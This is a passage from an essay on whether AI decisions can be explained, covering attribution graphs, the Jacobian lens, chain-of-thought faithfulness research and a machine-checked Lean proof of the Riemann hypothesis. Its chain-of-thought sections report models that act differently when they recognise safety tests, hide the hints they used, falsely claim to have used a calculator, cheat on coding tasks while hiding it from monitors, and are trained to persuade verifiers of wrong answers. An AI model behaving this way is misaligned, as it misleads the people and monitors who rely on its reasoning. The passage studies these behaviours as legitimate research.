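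Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the features and connections that have little influence on the output. The usual settings keep about a tenth of the features and explain about a fifth less of the behaviour. The researchers can choose how much detail to remove. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

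Many of the remaining features differ in ways that don't matter for the prompt, so researchers read passages of text that activate each feature, label it, and merge similar features by hand. In the merged graph for Dallas, the "Dallas" group feeds a "Texas" group, and the word "capital" feeds a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" group and the capital-naming group both lead to a group that promotes the word "Austin". Researchers also found signs of a shortcut alongside these two steps.

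So far the diagram describes only the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They fixed the labels and groups first, then suppressed one group at a time. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

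This tests whether an account is faithful, because a merely plausible one would give no reason to expect Sacramento. The test is coarse, though, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the layer at which the change had the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed the first feature in each of a set of pairs and compared what happened with the influence that the graphs assign to those pairs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. The substitute and original models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew with every further layer.

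### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe several causes of failure, at least two of which would matter in a hospital.

One problem is the error terms, which nobody can interpret. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal, because the part of the graph for the scrambled words was nearly all error. The features had come from more ordinary text and fitted this prompt badly. Intensive-care patients with rare combinations of illnesses might cause the same problem.

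The other is attention. The method copies the attention pattern from the original run, so the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, labelled A to C. The graph for its answer, "B", led back to a feature that was active at option B because that was the correct one. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The bed list is more like this question than like the one about Dallas, since the system has to pick names from a list after looking up facts in 60 files.

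Graphs also show only the features that are active. Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to find these features among tens of millions of inactive ones. A patient might likewise lose a bed because a feature that usually counts in a patient's favour never became active.

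### A decision of 10,000 tokens

Reading a graph takes a trained person one to two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues, and testing it can take longer. Anthropic spoke of "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so reading graphs for all 10,000 tokens of the hospital system's reasoning would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or six to twelve years of full-time work.

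That is far less than 63 million years. Thirty trained people could do it in two to five months, so a public inquiry could get through the graphs, though not the raw arithmetic. But if the method succeeded as often as it did with Haiku, 7,500 of the 10,000 tokens would lack a satisfying account. That number could be higher because the hospital's prompt includes 60 patients' files and the graphs grow with the length of the prompt.

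Most of those tokens are probably not worth tracing. The hospital could trace only the 60 verdicts, in 60 to 120 hours. The trouble is that a graph for the word "refused" might lead back to the words "poor outlook", which the model wrote three pages earlier, and someone would then have to trace those. If an explanation ran through four such tokens and each tracing had an independent one-in-four chance of success, the whole chain would succeed once in 256 attempts. (The chances are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

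Software already draws the graphs, and Anthropic (2025) released a version for models whose parameters anyone can download. The hours go into reading them.

### Handing the reading to other models

Language models already write labels for features, and researchers score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and then predict from each label how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The labels for more than a thousand neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but most scored poorly. Ameisen and colleagues also used language models to judge how interpretable their features were, and found that features scored much higher than single neurons and that larger sets of features scored higher than smaller ones.

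For the graphs, the researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also tried to automate the merging of features, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. By late 2025, AI agents were carrying out some investigations, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed among the field's successes. This saves people time, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the agents' interpretations, the same problem METR's investigators had with their agents' reports.

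A feature's label can seem to fit and still be wrong. For sums of two numbers below 100, researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 possible problems and see exactly what it responds to. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied only on examples of text. They thought one feature responded to answers ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. In medicine nobody can test every case, and a refusal could be just or unjust depending on whether a feature represents "old" or "unlikely to survive".

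### Words that the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, that avoids much of the labelling by reading internal activity directly as words. The method calculates how a tiny change in the numbers at one layer would change the numbers at the last layer, which determine the model's next word. This is the derivative ∂*h*_final/∂*h*, where *h* is the list of numbers at the chosen layer. Averaging it over a thousand prompts, and over current and later positions in the text, gives one fixed table per layer. The table turns any activity at that layer into a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are the words that such activity generally tends to make the model produce, whether or not the model produces them in this text.

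Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. They made the same kind of swap on 50 prompts that each required one unstated intermediate step. The model gave the answer that fit the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

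The hospital could apply the lens to all 10,000 tokens. At the 25 layers that Gurnee and colleagues report on, this would produce 250,000 lists of words, which a computer could quickly search for "old" or "dialysis". Finding a word would not prove that the model's answer depended on it. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and asked it either to name a famous author in the passage's language or to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens both times. When they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model's choice of author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

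Failing to find a concept also doesn't prove that the model didn't use it. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of how long each line is, yet it broke the lines in about the right place while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. So even if a search of the hospital's log never turned up "old", age might still have played a part without showing up, as line length did.

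The patterns the lens picks up account for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Anthropic.

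### The dispute over aims

Researchers disagree about whether to keep seeking a complete account of how a model works. In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more work on interpretability and said he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. One of his reasons was that the law requires some decisions to be explainable.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing each molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a model with terabytes of parameters to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model instead. Any summary would also leave out rare cases, where the dangers often lie. They add that interpretability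 research has a poor record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers.

The argument about size applies to descriptions of the whole model. A single decision can have a short explanation even when the whole model does not. The account of the Dallas answer, for example, fits in a sentence. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, as the scrambled request shows. On the field's track record, Hendrycks and Hiscott do not discuss the attribution graphs published two months earlier, but these are a weak counterexample because the method satisfied its own developers on only a quarter of prompts.

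They would rather work from the top down, by looking for broad patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthening or weakening them. Lindsey and colleagues had already defended the opposite approach. They argue that simple tools can test an idea about a model, but that coming up with the idea will often be the hardest part. For example, they had expected Haiku to write rhyming couplets by improvising until the last word of the line, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the second line began. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the underlying premise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that there is a well-defined sense in which an explanation fits a model.

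Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, no longer has complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reported that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, the team proposes that researchers pick a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge their work by whether it succeeds at the task. Complete reverse engineering remains "one bet among several".

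Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it could often recognise them as tests. Researchers found a pattern of activity linked to this recognition by comparing just two prompts. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. This method didn't require anyone to understand most of what the model was doing, and features from a sparse decomposition did no better.

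*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen measure of performance improves. DeepMind's team also sees the danger, and gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit internal signs that a model is about to lie. Such a detector would pass a test made of those cases but miss real deception. The team also replies that the task can itself test understanding, if researchers use their account of a model to predict something new and then check whether it happens. A hospital could do the same by asking staff who have read the account to predict the verdict on a sixty-first patient.

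How much understanding the hospital needs depends on what it wants to claim. If a graph and a successful swap show that the system refused one man because of his age, the hospital has learned something important even though most of the computation remains unexplained. But it would need an account with hardly any gaps to assure the public that no patient's poverty ever counted against them. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily miss one.

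## What a model's own explanation is worth

Attribution graphs are slow to read, but a language model can explain itself in plain English within seconds. It may write a chain of thought before it answers, and anyone can ask it to explain its answer afterwards. A chain of thought can help produce the answer, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. But if a doctor asks the model about the bed list once it is finished, the reply comes too late to have affected the list.

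Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought also treat it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Adding 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas answer in 2025 also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum's rough size, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out only its last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

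The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so someone who checked the explanation line by line would find no mistake, but it isn't how Haiku did it.

According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments to its parameters produced correct answers. If the daughter asks why her father didn't get a bed, the model may likewise write the paragraph a consultant would have written, whether or not it reached its verdict that way.

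A chain of thought is sometimes more accurate, though an inaccurate one can also look like ordinary working. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal activity, which included taking the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When the prompt proposed a final answer to such a problem, Haiku worked backwards from that answer to choose steps that would lead to it.

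### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced an easier test that doesn't require looking inside the model. They added cues to their prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a later version of the test. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option chosen at random. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenter measures how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The experimenter doesn't need to know everything that influenced the answer, because they added one influence themselves and saw the answer change.

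Anthropic's 2025 study gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't take length as a sign of honesty.

Young ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions, a written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

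The judge had to decide whether, according to the reasoning, the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a looser test, accepting any reasoning with telltale words such as "professor" and sending the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge (%) | Acknowledged, by the looser test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
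| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags on the question give this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The results of the keyword search and the judge differ most in the cases involving the professor. A chain of thought can mention his opinion, give a separate argument, and still arrive at his answer, which would pass a keyword search but not the judge. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent to the professor's opinion would be a senior consultant's note in a patient's file.

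These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests the score was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model was perhaps a newer version. No one labelled the cases by hand.

The hint may also not have caused some of the switches. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that would have changed its answer anyway counts as influenced. When Young only moved the target option to the top of the list, models switched to it 186 times. If the earlier-conversation hint didn't cause 186 of the 650 switches counted under it, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in none of those 186, then models mentioned that hint in about 50 per cent of the switches it caused, instead of 35.5.

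How much a doctor can conclude from an omission in the reasoning depends on how often the model acknowledges real influences. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the father's age influenced his refusal, and then finds no mention of age in the chain of thought. Assume that the model never mentions age when it played no part. If the model acknowledges real influences 25 per cent of the time, the chance that age mattered falls only to 43 per cent. At Young's average of 69.7 per cent, it falls to 23 per cent.

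Which text she reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains and in none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though part of the gap could arise because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Either way, a family that receives only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

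*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which some reasoning models denied seeing any hints in a question and then used one. Whether a model reports a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hints have been planted. Suppose someone asks a model whether patient A is frailer than patient B and, in a separate conversation, whether B is frailer than A. If it says yes both times and gives a different argument each time, its answers probably didn't come from those arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies in standard tests. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

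*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The steps in a chain may all have happened. But the hint experiment counts only cases where the hint apparently changed the answer, and the daughter would want to know about that kind of influence.

### When the model has to write it down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from August 2025, interprets the same kind of experiment more hopefully. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model has to use for a task too long to do in one go, but doesn't need for something it can work out at once. The three Anthropic hints that METR copied were so easy that every model it tested could get the answer from them without writing anything.

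METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured how confident a model was in a clue's answer when it had to respond immediately. For some clues that confidence was practically zero, so the model needed to write before answering to use them.

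Of the 21,272 transcripts with clues of this difficult kind, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

The standard behind that figure is lenient. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This passes because the model states the steps, even though its account of where they came from is false. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even on hard clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use clues reliably. Its researchers re-read only the transcripts that an AI judge had flagged as unfaithful, so the count would miss any unfaithful ones that the judge passed.

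METR then asked whether a reader who hadn't seen the clue could tell that the model had used it. Reasoning that makes this possible is called *monitorable*, even if the model doesn't tell the truth about itself. An AI detector that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer caught 99.3 per cent of the cases where the model had used a clue, and raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of the transcripts without a clue. At those rates, if a hidden influence affected one decision in a hundred, only about one alarm in five would be right. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

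For the hospital, METR's result is reassuring about elaborate schemes, which a model could hardly carry out without writing some of the steps. It is less reassuring about prejudice, because marking down a patient for being old takes no working out, much like using an easy clue. METR's detector also caught about 99 per cent of the easiest clues, but a correct answer to a hard maths problem stands out when the working doesn't lead to it. A prejudiced refusal would be harder to spot, because almost any intensive-care patient's file contains respectable reasons for refusing.

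### Teaching a strong model to convince a weak one

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed what happens without such training. They rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

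The alternative is a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier when it plays the *helpful* role, and for incorrect ones that do so when it plays the *sneaky* role.

Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, half of them correct and half incorrect. The prover then trains against that verifier. In its sneaky role, the prover produces persuasive mistakes that the next verifier learns from, so sounding right on its own helps the prover less and less.

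Small changes to the reward affected how well the training worked. In the best version, the prover lost a point for any solution that the verifier scored below average for that problem, whether or not it was correct. Another version, which put correctness first and convincingness second, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky roles drifted into different writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

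As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions contained several obvious errors, while a later one had a single mistake in translating the word problem into an equation. The helpful prover solved more problems correctly, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and far more often correct, though less often correct than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

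A hospital that insisted on readable reasoning might therefore get a system that made more mistakes, though it is hard to predict how many more from results on school arithmetic. The size of the verifier also matters. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and when the two were equal, the verifier stopped improving. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak for the task. People could one day be too weak to verify the work of a much more capable system.

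The method also depends on knowing the right answers, which are available for maths problems but not for the bed list. Without them, nobody can tell which role a solution fits.

Even where the training works, it helps readers check a result but doesn't address whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues say that a legible solution lets a reader verify the result "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". They suggest that developers could avoid the tax by letting a model reason in any way and then write a separate proof. The readable text would then be an explanation written afterwards, like Haiku's account of carrying the one. That is fine for arithmetic, where carrying the one proves that the sum is 95. But a refusal has no such proof, and a separate justification would tell the daughter little about what counted against her father.

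Later research on how training changes the chain of thought has had mixed results. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found that rewarding correct answers made models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, until the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Young also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Penalising what a model writes can backfire, though. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

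### Telling a better account from a better-looking one

A model under pressure to write readably may produce clearer and truer accounts, or it may only learn what readers like. Readers' approval rises in both cases, so it can't show which has happened. Kirchner and colleagues showed that approval and correctness can diverge widely by training some provers only to convince a verifier. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, this could push the share of correct solutions below 20 per cent, and the verifier didn't withstand it until the fourth round of training.

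A fairer test mixes correct solutions with incorrect ones that a model has written to persuade, and counts separately how often readers accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. If readers accept more of both after training, the training has only made the solutions look more convincing. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, training made the model's helpful solutions easier for the contractors to judge over the rounds, but it also made the sneaky ones harder to judge. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

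Developers can test whether an account is faithful by repeating the hint experiment before and after the training, with the same hints and the same judge. The hospital could similarly rerun the father's case with his age changed from 70 to 50. If he now gets a bed and neither chain of thought mentions his age or anything that follows from it, the account has left out something that affected the decision.

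Another test is to edit the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models can reach the right answer despite such damage. If the hospital's system names the same 40 patients after someone deletes half its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. Rewording tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the text or on some pattern in the exact words that a human reader would miss.

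A chain of thought can pass the editing test and still mislead. Haiku's backwards reasoning about the cosine might pass, since its made-up steps did lead to the answer the user had suggested. Suggesting a different answer would expose the backwards reasoning if the steps changed to match. Swapping internal features, as in the experiment that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", could also show where the answer came from, but only if researchers could find the right features.

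## A proof of 17 million lines: checked by machine, then shortened

If the hospital can't tell whether the model's account of itself is true, it could check the bed list directly instead. Mathematicians have the strongest tool for this kind of check. They can write a proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program tests every step. In November 2026 they used Lean to check a proof that nobody had read in full, including the mathematician who released it.

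The proof concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error doesn't grow much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

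On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note came with no paper, only an archive of Lean code with 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Reading its 17.4 million lines at five seconds each would take about twelve years of full-time work. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's contribution "might make zero sense" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

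He also said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Three days later he apologised and said the figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The code was real, though he acknowledged much of it was unnecessary.

### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks that each such function is given a proof of the statement it requires. If a step requires a proof that a number is even, for example, the kernel rejects a proof that the number is positive. Each step relies only on axioms, definitions and results that have already passed, so a longer proof takes more time to check but no more insight.

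Like Susan, Beisbart's super-scientist, the kernel confirms every step without showing how the steps connect. Its check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Claude could have made thousands of mistakes along the way without it mattering, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

A file can still pass without proving what it appears to prove. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes several ways this can happen. An author can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. An author can also write "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap for now. Other commands hand part of the checking to a much larger program outside the kernel.

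Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, which exposes the first trick. Alpöge released five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four versions for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These let a mathematician treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, treat equivalent objects as the same, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result. A search of the text also found no "sorry" and none of the commands that bypass the kernel.

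The kernel could have a bug, as earlier versions of Lean did. Programmers have written other kernels from scratch in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. One of them, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems need and found no errors. Two more, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

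On 21 November, one day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, endorsed a joint statement of "full confidence" that the proof was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A few of the slowest checks were still running, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was waiting for one of them. None of the checks rejected the proof.

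### The line that people had to read

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. For example, if the statement accidentally covered only zeros of the zeta function with a real part greater than 1, every kernel would accept a correct proof of it. The proof would be easy but worthless, because the function has no such zeros.

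Users on the Lean community's chat server list a changed statement and added axioms among the typical faults in claimed proofs. One remedy they suggest is a challenge file, which contains the statement to be proved and depends only on Mathlib. A program called Comparator can then check whether a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

Mathlib already had a suitable statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of these functions and stated the hypothesis formally, well before Alpöge's proof existed. In words, their statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement leaves that point out.)

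People read this statement and the definitions behind it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement, and the Mathlib files in his archive matched the official copies byte for byte. There was also indirect evidence that the definitions were correct. Loeffler and Stoll had used their definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, and the proof would probably have failed if these were faulty. Checkers then combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

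The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That holds only if the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, which people had to check. To do so, they had to read only a sentence and its definitions instead of 17.4 million lines.

Mathematicians have to check a proof in ordinary prose by reading it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, after about 10,000 of its AI agents had worked on the problem. Almost a month later mathematicians were still checking whether it was correct, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. They were also still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. His work became public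 on the same day as Alpöge's. Any number theorist could read Masullo's draft, but number theorists became confident in the machine-checked archive first, even though nobody could read it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians and philosophers had argued about unreadable proofs long before this one. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and showed that the smallest such map had to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that if a map containing it needed five colours, then so did some smaller map. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest,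 so no map needs five colours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this argument changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole proof and see that it was right. No person had surveyed the computer's part of this one, so Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

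Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a genius among Martian mathematicians. At first the others can follow Simon's proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to follow, and eventually they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" had much the same form, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

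Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and doesn't affect whether it is one. On his view, Alpöge's archive was already a proof on 20 November, and the checkers confirmed this on the 21st.

"Simon says" describes anyone who deferred to Claude and believed the Riemann hypothesis on its word alone. The people who ran the kernels had more than Claude's word. A kernel is a short program with a fixed set of rules, so programmers can survey and rewrite it even though they can't survey the proof. Most mathematicians have done neither and defer to the people who have. Those people can explain exactly what the kernel rules out, but nobody can do that for Claude.

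### From 17 million lines to 76,000

An AI looking for any valid proof does not need to find a short one. Maier reports that Alpöge himself expected a massive simplification of the argument.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted two rewritten editions that prove the same five theorems.

| Edition | Lines of code | Reduction | Full-time reading at five seconds a line |
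|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | – | 12 years |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 58 times shorter | 10 weeks |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 229 times shorter | under 3 weeks |

These counts exclude the new editions' comments and blank lines. With those included, the editions have about 477,000 and 113,000 lines, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels and Comparator, and all of them accepted it after five hours. The only way to show that a short version existed was to find one, as with Kolmogorov complexity.

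Lines of code are a poor guide to how much a person would have to read. The length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, called the *de Bruijn factor* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), varies enormously. *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (Mehta) reports that the company had AI agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, and that its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate the compact edition would fill 36 pages, but the written accounts of the Riemann proof that appeared within days run to more than a thousand.

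### What people could follow by early December

The outline of the proof is fairly easy to understand. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide from a project by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into one difficult estimate and two familiar steps that follow from that estimate.

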